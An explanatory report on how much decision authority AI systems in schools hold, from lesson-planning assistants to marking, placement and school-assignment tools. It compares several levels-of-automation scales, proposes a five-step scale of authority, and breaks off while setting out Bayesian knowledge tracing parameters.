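# Decision authority in educational AI: from assistive tools to systems that mark and place students

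## AI systems in education and the decisions they touch

Artificial intelligence (AI) in education is a loose term for software that drafts teaching material, tutors students, sorts information about them, marks their work or helps to choose the course and school they attend. Some of this software only gives a teacher a text to use or discard, while some produces a result that changes what a student is allowed to study next year. Following one student through a school year is the easiest way to see the difference.

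A thirteen-year-old is in her last year before upper secondary school. In September her maths teacher has to decide whether she should practise fractions more or try equations for the first time. The teacher can decide from memory and a look at her exercise book, but software can also make this choice. *Teaching for today's world*, a report on a teacher survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a system on Singapore's national learning platform that analyses students' answers, infers which concepts they have mastered and recommends what to work on next.

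When a student writes short answers in history, her teacher can comment on them over the weekend. Singapore's education platform has a tool that gives students comments immediately, so that teachers can spend their time on more targeted help.

In December a student sits a test and gets a mark. Software may propose a mark for a teacher to confirm, check the teacher's mark against its own, or enter its mark directly in her record. In spring the school decides whether she will take the higher or the lower maths course, and a program may compute the level from her results. Then she applies for a place at an upper secondary school. An admissions officer may read her file, a program may rank the applicants, or a city may run one central procedure that matches thousands of families' choices to the places available.

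These decisions affect one another. In December 2025 the Department for Education's *School and college voice*, a survey panel in England, asked 425 secondary school leaders how their schools used the results of end-of-unit or end-of-year tests in the first years of secondary school. Of these leaders, 87% said the results supported decisions about setting or streaming, which means grouping students by attainment. A program that only marks a test may therefore influence the choice of course several months later, and a two-point error matters much more to a student near a boundary between groups than to other students.

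### Eight test systems

Eight kinds of system will serve as test cases. They are types, and real products often combine several of them.

- A lesson-planning assistant takes a teacher's request, such as a topic and an age group, and returns a draft lesson or worksheet to the teacher.
- A teacher dashboard takes students' answers and activity records and shows the teacher a summary of who is getting on and who is stuck.
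- An adaptive maths platform takes a student's answers so far and gives the student the next exercise.
- A course recommender takes a student's record and interests and shows the student a list of courses to consider.
- A dropout risk score takes attendance, marks and similar records and gives school staff an estimate of how likely a student is to leave early.
- An essay marker takes a student's text and returns a mark, sometimes with comments, to a teacher or an exam board.
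- A course placement tool takes test results and earlier marks and gives the school a course level for each student.
- A school assignment system takes families' ranked choices, the number of places and the priority rules, and gives the education authority and each family the offer of a school.

These descriptions do not determine how a school uses the output. One school may treat the essay marker's result as a second opinion, while another using the same software copies it into the gradebook. The student's position is very different in the two schools.

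### Authority, assessment and stakes

Decision authority is the power to start, settle, veto or override a decision about a student's education. A dropout risk score can start a decision if every student above a certain score goes on the agenda of a staff meeting, where staff settle what to do. A placement tool settles a decision if the course level it assigns goes directly into the timetable. A head of department has a veto if they can block that level, and an override if they can replace it with another. Software holds none of these powers by itself. People arrange for its output to take effect, and "the system's authority" is shorthand for that arrangement.

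Marking can be part of formative or summative assessment. Formative assessment aims to improve learning while it goes on and has no effect on a final grade. Summative assessment counts towards a grade, a qualification or progression to the next stage. IFF Research's *Technology in schools survey 2024 to 2025 research report*, a study for the Department for Education, defines them more briefly, describing formative assessments as part of day-to-day activities and summative ones as "exams and tests". This definition is practical for a questionnaire, but it classifies assessments by occasion, and the same occasion can serve both purposes. When the Department for Education asked teachers of English and maths how their departments used the results of summative tests, 93% said that they used them to find gaps in students' understanding, which is a formative use. (Only 110 teachers answered this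 question, so the exact figure deserves some caution.) For the student, the important difference is how the result is used. The same essay-marking program does formative work when it comments on a first draft and summative work when an exam board uses it to mark the final paper.

The stakes of a decision depend on how much it changes a student's opportunities and how hard it is to undo. A badly chosen maths exercise wastes ten minutes, and the platform may correct the choice using the next day's answers. But the effects of such choices can add up if the platform keeps a student on easy material all year. A student's assignment to a school is hard to reverse once the places at other schools are filled.

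Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a system is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. If a company sells an essay-marking program to a school or exam board that runs it on students' work, the company is the provider and the school or board is the deployer. The provider usually knows more about how the program arrives at a mark, while the deployer knows how the mark is then used.

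### Capability, independence and authority

Discussions of AI in schools often conflate three properties of a system. Capability is how difficult a task the system can do and how well it does it. Independence is how far it runs without a person starting it, steering it or checking its steps. Authority, as defined above, is how far its output determines a decision.

The word "autonomous" is one source of the confusion. Ofqual, the regulator of qualifications in England, used it in a 2024 policy paper for tools "enabled to make decisions that do not involve a human in the process". That phrase combines independence (no human in the process) with authority (making decisions). In its notice *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, BATOD, a British association of teachers of deaf children, reports that Ofqual keeps the same approach in a newer publication.

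The definition works well enough for Ofqual's purpose, which is to separate AI from other software. The same paper gives computer-based marking as an example of something that is not AI, provided that human experts have clearly set the marking rules and the program cannot adapt beyond them. But such a program can have a great deal of authority. Even if it only compares ticked boxes with a list of right answers, its total may be the student's final mark. Although the fixed rules do not make that mark less final, they do give the student some protection, since the experts can state in advance what any answer will earn and anyone can check the total.

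A lesson-planning assistant may run on one of the most capable language models on sale, but its output does not determine any decision about a student, because a teacher reads the draft and can discard it.

A system can also work independently without having authority over decisions, or have authority with little independence. A dashboard may refresh itself every night without human input and still leave every decision to the teacher. If a teacher instead pastes essays into a chatbot one at a time and copies each mark into the gradebook without reading the essay, the chatbot has hardly any independence, since a person carries out every step around it, but its output determines the mark.

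Researchers have already made part of this separation. In *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) report on a June 2025 workshop where specialists from several disciplines discussed how teachers and students can keep control over what AI does. They separate capability from independence, using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of "agency without intelligence" to argue that systems need careful human oversight as they become more autonomous, regardless of how intelligent they are. They also address authority, calling for teachers and learners to remain decision-makers who can interpret, adapt or override what a system produces.

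The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) distinguishes generative AI, which produces new text, images or code, from older systems that mainly classify, recognise patterns or predict. This distinction helps explain how the tools work, but it gives little guidance on how much authority a system has over decisions, because the same generative model can write a worksheet and mark an exam.

In practice the three properties affect one another. An exam board has more reason to rely on a marking program that agrees closely with experienced examiners, and Viberg and colleagues warn that pressure to save money and time may lead institutions towards full automation. A system that becomes more capable can therefore be given more authority later. But someone has to choose to hand the decision over, and others can dispute whether evidence of accurate marking justifies that choice.

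### How much schools use AI

Teachers' use of AI is now common in several countries. In the United States, Gallup found that 59% of school educators had used AI tools in the last year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). Surveys by the EdWeek Research Center show a sudden rise in the share of teachers using AI, from 34% in 2023 and 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why*). Growth has since levelled off, according to Langreo's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (November 2026). In England, the Department for Education found in December 2025 that 82% of primary teachers and 78% of secondary teachers had used generative AI in their work.

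Students use AI too. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, from its international study of fifteen-year-olds, reports that 46% of students across member countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

Among English teachers who had used generative AI, 75% in primary schools and 84% in secondary schools had made classroom resources with it. The figures for "assessments, plagiarism checks, marking and feedback" were 8% and 34%. The secondary figure is equivalent to roughly a quarter of all secondary teachers, but the survey doesn't show how many of them let software mark, because the item combines writing a quiz, looking for copied text, commenting on a draft and setting a mark. Those uses give software very different amounts of authority.

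The OECD's 2024 data on lower secondary teachers show a similar pattern under a wider definition of AI that includes predictions and suggested decisions. About one teacher in three had used AI. Of these, 64% had used it to generate lesson plans or activities, 26% to assess or grade student work, and 25% to review data on participation or performance.

Some uses are hard to classify even when they are clearly labelled. Wespieser reports in *From novelty to normal* that 39% of British teachers use AI for school reports. If a teacher has already made up her mind about a student and wants help with the wording, the tool is a writing aid. If she gives it a list of marks and lets it work out what to tell the parents, the tool has some part in the judgement.

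These surveys all ask teachers and students only about tools they choose to use. They miss systems such as a school district's risk scores or an education authority's school assignment system, which may affect every student in a class without the teacher ever opening them. The figures are therefore fairly good evidence about lesson-planning assistants but weak evidence about the systems that most influence decisions. AI use by exam boards is even harder to measure. The notice relayed by BATOD says only that awarding organisations, the bodies that issue qualifications, are continuing "to test and explore possible uses of AI".

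### Why anyone wants an ordering

Ranking AI systems by how much they decide would help schools, most often when they are buying products. A school cannot examine every product with equal care, and many have no established way to examine any. IFF Research found that 35% of school leaders in England had some plan or mechanism for monitoring whether their technology worked, down from 41% two years earlier, and that 22% had a formal evaluation plan. A school with little time would do well to check a placement tool before a worksheet generator. It would want to know whether the worksheets are correct and suit the class, and whether the placement tool puts students in the right course and who can change the result when it does not.

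A regulation covering everything called AI would include worksheet generators but miss marking programs that follow fixed rules. Regulators can write a narrower rule by focusing on decision authority. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a January 2026 working paper on high-stakes marking, Ofqual takes the position that using AI as the sole means of determining a student's mark does not comply with its regulations. This rule applies whenever the software's output alone determines the mark, however capable the software is.

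When a student gets the wrong mark, the provider, the school and the teacher may each blame one of the others. One of the conditions for meaningful oversight that Viberg and colleagues take from earlier work is that people's responsibilities should match their actual capacity for control. It seems unfair to blame a teacher for a mark she could not change, or a software company for a school's decision to set final grades with a practice tool. Applying the condition requires knowing who could have made a different decision.

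Many teachers have to decide how to use AI without guidance. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Malek Ash and Senseman, reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers from February and March 2026. Only 18% had received any formal guidance on AI from their school's administrators, and 58% had received no guidance, formal or informal, on using it for grading and feedback. Among those who had guidance on grading, 54% said it neither encouraged nor discouraged using AI.

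A high position on a scale of decision authority does not by itself count against an AI system. Viberg and colleagues point out that automating some tasks, even without human oversight, can give teachers and students more control overall if the time saved goes into work where their judgement matters more. Even a simple five-step scale, from software that assists to software whose decisions a person reviews only on appeal, has to rate a system as a particular school or education authority uses it, because the same essay marker may advise in one school and decide in another.

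## Levels of automation and criteria for decision authority

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles remotely and what changes as a computer takes over more of the searching and handling. The scale has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything.

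Sheridan later explained in a book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that he and Verplank wanted the ten levels to show how much lies between full automation and none, because many people thought of a system as either automated or not. An older guide to dividing the work was Fitts's 1951 list of what people and machines each do better, such as exercising judgement for people and applying great force smoothly for machines. The book calls the list out of date because computers and sensors have overtaken people in several of its categories. The ten levels have dated less because they describe who does what, regardless of who is better at it.

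The original table fills three pages, and later writers usually shorten it. The middle column below paraphrases a short version reprinted in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025). The right-hand column applies it to the choice of a maths course.

| Level | What the computer does | Choosing a student's maths course |
|---|---|---|
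| 1 | Gives no help | The teacher decides from her own records |
| 2 | Offers every option | The program lists all the courses open to the student |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the two that best fit her results |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It names the higher course |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | It enters the higher course once the teacher confirms |
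| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It enters the course on Friday unless the teacher objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It enters the course and sends the teacher a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It enters the course, and the teacher has to look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects the case for notice | It sends notices only for cases that its own rules pick out |
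| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | It enters the course, and the teacher hears nothing |

For a school, the most important step is from level 5 to level 6. If the teacher is off sick at level 5, the student has no course, and somebody will notice. At level 6, the program places her in the course it picked. The program makes the same suggestion at both levels, and the teacher has the same right to refuse it.

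Different parts of the ten-level scale measure different things. From level 2 to level 4 the system offers fewer options, between levels 5 and 6 it stops needing approval and acts unless the person objects, and from level 7 upwards the person learns less about what it has already done. Real systems can combine features of different levels. For example, a program might list every course open to a student but enrol her in the first one if she has not chosen by Friday, which combines the full list of level 2 with the deadline of level 6.

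The levels also end with the action and cover little about undoing it. A school can move a student to another course in October, and how easily it can do so matters a great deal to her.

Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on how to use them. Sheridan replies in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the 1978 report was never meant to give any. His reply is fair, but it is also a reason to be wary of turning a level directly into a rule, since Level 7 may be sensible for choosing a practice exercise and a poor idea for choosing a school.

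### A level for each part of a task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it, each of which can be automated to a different level. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They argued that this choice matters because automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them.

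A system that scores students' dropout risk can combine very high and very low levels of automation. Every night, software collects attendance and marks from the school's records and computes a score for each student, so gathering and analysing the data happen without a person. A head of year then decides whether to call the family and makes the call herself. A single level for the whole system would average these stages and hide what the family most wants to know, which is whether a person decided to call them.

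Dividing the task also shows that a good deal of automation carries no authority. Ziadeh and Knoche describe a system that carries out an action at level 10 after the user has decided on it, and then suggests one possible insight from the data at level 4. Similarly, a gradebook that emails parents every mark a teacher enters acts entirely on its own, but only on decisions the teacher has already made.

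Authority over a decision lies mostly in choosing an option and in whatever connects that choice to the action. Gathering and analysing information can still shape the result. If the head of year sees only the ten students with the highest scores, she can decide freely about those ten but will never consider the eleventh. In many of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed, the system did the whole analysis, such as finding students in need of help, and the user only agreed or disagreed with the result. None of those studies investigated what the users wanted. A teacher might well prefer to choose which records count and leave the arithmetic to the software.

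### Six levels for the classroom

Inge Molenaar, a professor of education and artificial intelligence at Radboud University, applied levels of automation to teaching in the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021). She adapted the six levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars, which draw on the work of Parasuraman and colleagues. In a car, the driver has control at levels 0 to 2, and the technology has control from level 3 up. Molenaar puts the teacher in the driver's position. For each level, she describes how much the teacher controls, how closely the teacher has to monitor the technology, and whether the technology can hand control back.

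| Level | Teacher's control | Teacher's monitoring | Hand-back | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: teacher only | Full | No technology to monitor | None needed | Teaching without organising software |
| 1: teacher assistance | Full | Full | None needed | Teacher dashboards |
| 2: partial automation | Most tasks | Full, often through a dashboard | The teacher watches throughout | Snappet |
| 3: conditional automation | Shared, with more tasks given to the technology | Continues | The technology alerts the teacher at critical moments | Cognitive Tutor |
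| 4: high automation | None in general, within one subject area | Not required | Only in exceptional cases | MathSpring |
| 5: full automation | None | None | None | Alelo, as a possible future |

Snappet and Cognitive Tutor both select maths problems for individual students, but they are on different levels of automation. Snappet takes over a few specific tasks, such as selecting problems or giving feedback on a solution. Cognitive Tutor selects the problems and gives feedback on every step towards the answer. At level 3, the technology must also recognise the conditions under which it works well. If a student progresses more slowly than expected, it alerts the teacher, who finds out why and helps.

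MathSpring guides students in choosing learning goals and provides instruction, practice and feedback, and the teacher does not need to stand ready to take over. Molenaar notes in the OECD chapter that systems with this much control are uncommon and cover only a limited part of the curriculum. She gives no finished classroom example of level 5, but suggests that Alelo may develop in that direction. Alelo is a language-learning technology that analyses how students use a language and adjusts their goals and practice.

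The levels do not imply that schools should move toward full automation. Molenaar, who presented the model again in the *European Journal of Education* in 2022, writes that full automation may never be appropriate in education or medicine. *Six Grades of Automation*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), describes combining human and artificial intelligence at the levels of partial automation as promising.

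Hand-back is the most useful thing this model adds to the ten levels. A driver may have seconds to take the wheel, while a teacher can often wait until the next lesson to respond to an alert about slow progress. But the alert depends on the software detecting a problem. A system that monitors only speed won't alert the teacher to a student who keeps a good pace by copying a friend's answers.

The six levels cover control of the learning environment, meaning which problems a student gets, what feedback she receives and which goals she works towards. They do not cover grades or admission. A system that sets the final mark for an exam essay carries out one specific task, so its closest match would be level 2, alongside Snappet, even if no teacher ever sees the essay. A system that assigns students to schools does not fit sensibly at any level, because it does not organise learning.

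A system's level of automation is an imperfect guide to its decision authority, partly because the level rises with breadth. Technology at level 3 handles more tasks than at level 2, and technology at level 5 works across subjects, while level 4 covers only one. A system that performs a single task can still make the final decision on it.

Molenaar also divides the technology's work into detecting, diagnosing and acting. This combines choosing an action with carrying it out, which Parasuraman and colleagues separate in their four functions. Combining them does little harm when the action is to show the next fraction exercise. In course placement, however, a teacher's approval belongs between the choice and the action, and a model that combines the two has no place to record whether the teacher approved.

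### Levels defined by the user's role

AI agents are systems that take actions, such as searching the web or filling in a form, to carry out a request. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, ranks agents on five levels by the role they leave to the user. In its running example, one agent with the same model and tools receives the same request for a research report at every level.

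- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary of an article. The agent may suggest an action but does not carry it out until the user approves.
- At level 2 the user is a collaborator. User and agent divide the tasks between them, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences and feedback while it leads the work. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no means of taking over.
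- At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent turns to the user only when it cannot continue alone, for instance because it needs a password or a signature for a consequential action.
- At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The same agent appears at every level, so the levels cannot be distinguished by its capability. The essay treats autonomy as a decision by the developer, who can build a very capable agent that consults its user before each step. It considers level 1 well suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 to work with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. A teacher choosing the next exercises for thirty students makes many small decisions. The essay also warns that approvals at level 4 can become a formality. Research on human reviewers is still divided about this danger.

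The off-switch at level 5 stops all of the agent's activity, but it does not let the user correct one result and keep the rest. A headteacher is in much the same position if she can cancel the contract for a marking program but cannot change one student's mark.

Autonomy, in the essay's sense, is closest to independence, so even a level 5 agent need not have any authority over students. For example, the person who asked for the research report can still discard it.

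The essay proposes a test that makes the difference clearer. Evaluators would first let an agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it fell short of a chosen success rate, they would repeat the tasks with increasing help from a user until it succeeded, and the amount of help needed would determine its autonomy level. An exam board could use such a test to learn how much help an AI essay marker needs to mark well, but not whether staff check the marks before they count. The test is also hard to reconcile with the essay's argument that autonomy is separate from capability, because a more capable agent needs less help and so receives a higher level.

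The essay also suggests that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate when the agent's technical specification or operating environment changed. This rule would cover a new tool or a move to a different kind of software. It could easily miss a school that starts to count practice marks towards a final grade, because the program and the computers it runs on would not have changed.

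### The Agency Allocation Framework

*Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) presents the Agency Allocation Framework, a method for describing who holds authority over a particular choice in a student's learning. Its users start by naming one decision, then establish who can initiate it, who can veto it and who can override it. They do not assign it a level, because the framework has none.

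The framework's two components are control, which covers these three powers, and decision-making, which means choosing among options using the available information. Borchers and colleagues distinguish both from engagement, which researchers often measure by clicks, time spent or exercises completed. For example, a student can finish two hundred exercises in a week without deciding what to practise.

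One example is a student who gets stuck on a problem in a tutoring program. The first step in working through it is to specify the decision, which here is what she does next. On the screen, she may be able to request a hint, try again, ask a question, wait or give up. She could also ask her teacher or open a textbook, but the program neither offers nor records these options.

In the second step, the researcher identifies the people and systems involved. The student chooses whether to ask for a hint, but the program determines when hints are available and how many attempts she gets, and it may start explaining before she asks. Her school may also have limited the use of hints.

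The third step is to describe the choice architecture, which is how the system presents and arranges the options, including defaults, prerequisites, timing and the effort each option takes. For example, one program might show a hint automatically after several errors, so that a student who does not want help has to refuse it, while another shows the same hint only if she decides she needs it and asks. A list of features might not distinguish the two programs.

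The fourth step is evidence and accountability. The program's log records each hint, error and pause, but not whether the student felt able to refuse. Frequent use of hints may mean that she is gaming the program, that the hints help her, or that the program pushes them too hard. Borchers and colleagues want researchers to state how they could test each explanation and who would be responsible if it were true, but do not require them to settle on one.

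In the fifth step, the researcher sets the period over which to judge the consequences. Hints may help a student finish today's problems but give her less practice in judging when she needs help, and a study that ends with the lesson would miss the second effect.

The second step matters most for ordering systems because it drops the other scales' assumption that only one kind of human is involved: an operator for Sheridan and Verplank, a teacher for Molenaar and a user for the Knight Institute's essay. Borchers and colleagues point out that decisions in a school have layers. The institution sets the requirements, the platform turns them into screens and workflows, and an algorithm produces rankings, defaults or triggers. Teachers may approve, interpret or override the output, and parents may influence a student's goals or pace. The student may choose, resist or simply follow the suggestion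 on the screen. It is therefore of little use to ask how much control "the human" has when the teacher can change a course with one click and the student cannot change it at all.

The framework has limits that its makers acknowledge. They reviewed the proceedings of only one conference series, on learning at scale, and found ten relevant studies. Their worked example is a small decision during an exercise, and they leave decisions such as course recommendation to future research. They also list checks nobody has yet carried out, including whether two researchers who apply the framework to the same system describe it the same way. A school can use the framework to ask better questions before it buys a program, but it could not use the answers to rank two programs because the framework gives no order for ranking them.

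The framework also does not imply that students should decide as much as possible. A beginner in algebra, for example, may prefer that someone else pick the next exercise. Borchers and colleagues cite an experiment by Xie and others that gave students in a programming course different amounts of choice and information. Students with more of both were more engaged and motivated but did not learn more, which the experimenters attributed to the added burden of deciding.

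### Five questions about a decision

Together, these models suggest five criteria for judging how much of a decision a school has handed to a system: how specific its output is, what happens if nobody acts, who can stop it, when they can stop it, and how much of a burden stopping it places on them.

The criterion of specificity comes from the lower half of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer moves from offering a full list of options to suggesting just one. In education, it helps to first ask whether the output concerns a particular student. A worksheet on fractions does not, while a chart of a student's attendance does but contains no proposal. A recommendation such as "Higher maths course" is a proposal that someone can accept without changing it. A risk score of 0.8 lies between a chart and a proposal, and a school can turn it into a proposal by attaching an action to every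 score above 0.7.

To find out what happens if nobody acts, we can imagine that the responsible teacher is away for two weeks. Any outcome that still occurs is one the system can bring about alone. This distinguishes level 5 of the ten, where the system needs her approval, from level 6, where it acts unless she vetoes. A vendor can truthfully describe both as keeping the teacher in control, and the difference is easy to miss when watching the system at work because in both cases the teacher sees a suggestion and two buttons on a screen.

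The Agency Allocation Framework is the best guide to identifying which named roles can stop a decision. The answer should separate people who can change one student's result from those who can only switch off the whole system. It should also state what role the student has, because a teacher's power to override protects a student only if the teacher knows that something is wrong, and the student is often the first to know.

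Someone may be able to intervene before the outcome takes effect, during a fixed period, or afterwards. Molenaar's hand-back adds the question of who starts the intervention. A teacher may already be watching, or may depend on an alert. After the outcome has taken effect, the student or a parent usually starts the intervention, and they can do so only if somebody has told them what was decided and how to object.

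Of the criteria for decision authority, the older scales treat the effort and time needed to override a decision least fully. Borchers and colleagues include effort and timing in the choice architecture, and reversibility in the period of evaluation. A teacher may be able to override the system with one click, or may have to write a justification for each of 120 students. A student who challenges a decision may wait three weeks for an answer while the course goes on without her. If overriding a decision takes more time than a person will ever have, their power to do so is mainly a formality.

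These criteria deliberately leave out the stakes for the student. A program may have complete authority over something trivial, such as the order of ten practice questions. If the criteria included stakes, that program would move up the scale when the questions became more important, even though its authority had not changed.

### A five-step scale

No standard scale ranks educational AI by decision authority, so this report uses these criteria to build the five-step working scale below. The scale applies to one decision in one school or education authority at a time.

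| Step | Output | If nobody acts | Who can stop it, and when | Typical cost of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: assists | Material or a completed task, with no proposal about a student's standing | The draft remains unused | The person who asked for it, before use | Discarding or editing a draft |
| 2: informs | Facts or estimates about a student | Nothing changes for the student | Staff, who decide what follows from the information | Looking at other evidence |
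| 3: recommends | A specific option | The option does not take effect | The person who receives it, by declining | Choosing something else |
| 4: decides unless overruled | An outcome | The outcome takes effect | A designated person, before it takes effect or during routine monitoring | Noticing the problem and replacing the outcome |
| 5: decides, with human review only on appeal | An outcome | The outcome takes effect | A reviewer, after someone has appealed | Learning of the outcome, making a case and waiting |

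A lesson-planning assistant, at step 1, gives a teacher a worksheet, while a dashboard, at step 2, gives her a claim about a student, which may be wrong and may influence her view of that student. At step 3, the system recommends an action. A course recommender belongs at this step if students can ignore its list without losing anything.

A recommendation at step 3 takes effect only if a person acts on it, while a delegated decision at step 4 takes effect unless a person intervenes. A placement tool can move from step 3 to step 4 through a single change in its settings, from "save after approval" to "save automatically", even if the model, the data and the suggested courses stay the same.

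At step 4, someone is responsible for reviewing outcomes and has the means to replace them, whereas at step 5 nobody reviews an outcome until a student, parent or staff member objects. A school assignment system that sends offers directly to families is at step 5 if officials examine individual offers only on appeal. If families have no right of appeal, the system is beyond what step 5 describes, and anyone using the scale should say so.

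The steps do not correspond one-to-one with the ten levels. Steps 1 and 2 mostly concern gathering information, analysing it and preparing material, while the ten levels describe how a choice becomes an action. Levels 2 to 5 fall within step 3 because a person still has to choose or approve. Level 6 clearly belongs to step 4. Levels 7 to 10 can fall under step 4 or step 5, depending on whether someone routinely checks what the computer has done. When the computer notifies nobody, as at level 10, appeals are of little use because the people who might make them do not know there is a decision to appeal against.

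A system's step on the scale depends on how people use it. An essay-marking system whose marks count without human review unless a student complains is at step 5, even if the vendor calls it an adviser. If one product takes part in several decisions, each decision gets its own step, because averaging them would bring back the problem that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens solved by dividing the task.

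A five-step scale loses detail. A placement tool that gives a teacher ten minutes to object and one that gives her two months are both at step 4, and critics doubt that any single scale can capture such differences. The step number should therefore appear with the answers to the five questions.

### The adaptive maths platform on each scale

Suppose a maths platform serves a thirteen-year-old who is working on fractions and may be ready for equations. It records each of her answers, estimates which skills she has mastered and shows her the next exercise. She can ask for a hint but cannot change the topic. In most lessons, her teacher checks a dashboard that shows the names of stuck students in red, and can assign another exercise with two clicks. The decision here is which exercise the student gets next.

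| Model | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels | 7 or 8 | The platform acts first, and the teacher learns of it from an alert or by looking |
| Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions | High on all four | The platform records, estimates, selects and displays without a person |
| Molenaar's six levels in the OECD chapter | 2, with a feature of 3 | It controls a specific task while the teacher monitors, and it sends alerts |
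| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Closest to 4 | The teacher rarely needs to act, but has more control than an approver |
| The framework of Borchers and colleagues | No level | The platform initiates the choice, and the teacher can override it |
| Five-step scale | 4 | The exercise appears unless the teacher replaces it |

Both positions are correct because the two scales measure different things. The platform is near the top of the ten levels because it acts without anyone's approval. It is in the middle of Molenaar's scale because selecting exercises is a small part of what a maths teacher organises. A vendor could quote whichever number made the product look more modest or more advanced.

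The Knight Institute's levels fit least well because it is unclear who the user is. The essay defines the user as whoever makes the initial request. If that is the teacher who assigned the session, she resembles an approver who can also step in without being asked. If it is the student who opened the program, she is closer to an observer. She can close the laptop, but she has no say in the topic and answers the questions she is given.

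The Agency Allocation Framework includes people whom the numbered levels of automation leave out. The platform's developer decides how many correct answers count as mastery of a skill, and the school decides how much of the lesson takes place on the platform. The log records a student's answers and how long she took, but not whether she guessed or had help. Easy exercises may look successful when judged by her next answer, but less so when judged after a year.

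The output is a specific exercise that appears if nobody acts, but the teacher can replace it immediately in two clicks. This is step 4 on the five-step scale, which seems reasonable for a low-stakes decision that comes up dozens of times in a lesson.

Small changes in use would move the platform to a different step. If it showed the student three exercises and waited for her to pick one, it would be at step 3. If the teacher stopped opening the dashboard and checked a student's exercises only after a complaint, the platform would be at step 5, even though the dashboard would still show names in red.

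The school could also use the platform's estimates to place every student below a certain mastery score in the lower maths course in June, unless the head of department objects. The platform's position on Molenaar's scale would not change, because it would still select the same exercises in the same way. On the five-step scale, the school would have added another decision at step 4, about which course a student takes for a whole year.

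## Assistive tools for teaching and learning

Assistive tools, at step 1 of the five-step scale, propose nothing about a student's standing, meaning her marks, level and course, and any judgement of how well she is doing. Many people use the word "assistive" more loosely in everyday speech and would also apply it to the adaptive maths platform, even though it chooses every exercise by itself.

### Four tools at the boundary

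A lesson planner easily meets the definition because it only gives the teacher a draft. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review of research on schools, found that teachers who prepared lessons with AI spent less time planning and that the quality of the lessons did not fall. If a teacher uses a draft uncritically, a risk that Viberg and colleagues mention, any flaws in it can affect the whole class. But the draft contains no judgement about individual students, and the teacher can usually correct any problems in the next lesson.

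A dashboard that only shows the teacher how many answers a student got right is at step 2, although it also sounds like assistance, because its output describes a student and an error in such a description is harder to catch. Anyone who knows fractions can spot a wrong answer on a worksheet, but the teacher would have to go back to the student's answers to discover a wrong score on a dashboard.

Many dashboards also display inferences. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which one AI helps students with programming and another summarises each chat for the instructor. The number of chats is a count, but the at-risk indicator and the list of detected risks, such as relying too much on direct answers, are inferences. An instructor cannot verify them from the screen because it hides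 the chats by default. The designers also wanted to add suggestions for follow-up. A suggestion about what to do with a particular student is a recommendation, which is step 3.

On the British maths platform Eedi, an AI tutor has drafted chat messages that a human tutor approved, edited or replaced before the student saw them. Each draft responds to one student's mistake, so it is more personal than a worksheet. The drafting is still at step 1, because the draft is material for the human tutor to use and nothing reaches the student unless the tutor acts. The platform decides which students need a tutor's help, and sends them to one automatically when they get the first question in a unit wrong.

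An adaptive platform that picks each exercise without being asked does not fit the definition of an assistive tool. It has full authority over that choice unless a teacher steps in, which puts it at step 4, or at step 5 if nobody monitors the exercises. It seems assistive because each choice is small and the next one can correct it. "Assistive" can therefore describe low stakes as well as low authority, and this platform has only the low stakes.

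Teachers have good reason to delegate such choices. One Python course in Taipei typically set 15 practice problems in each of its ten modules. A teacher who wanted to approve every problem for each of thirty students would have to make 4,500 approvals.

### How a platform estimates mastery

To choose a suitable exercise, the platform must estimate what the student can already do. One widely used method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994, according to the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022). The method assumes that the student either has or has not learned each skill, such as adding fractions. The platform cannot observe this directly, so it estimates the probability that she has learned the skill and updates that estimate after every answer.

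The update uses four numbers, which *pyBKT* (2021), a description of software for the method, defines as follows:

- The prior is the probability that the student has learned the skill before the first exercise.
- The learning rate is the probability that a student who has not learned the skill learns it during an exercise.
- The guess rate is the probability that a student who has not learned the skill answers correctly anyway.
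- The slip rate is the probability that a student who has learned the skill answers incorrectly.

Developers can estimate the last three from the logs of earlier students. The example below uses the values in *BEAGLE* (2026), a method for simulating learners: a prior of 0.10, a learning rate of 0.25, a guess rate of 0.20 and a slip rate of 0.05.

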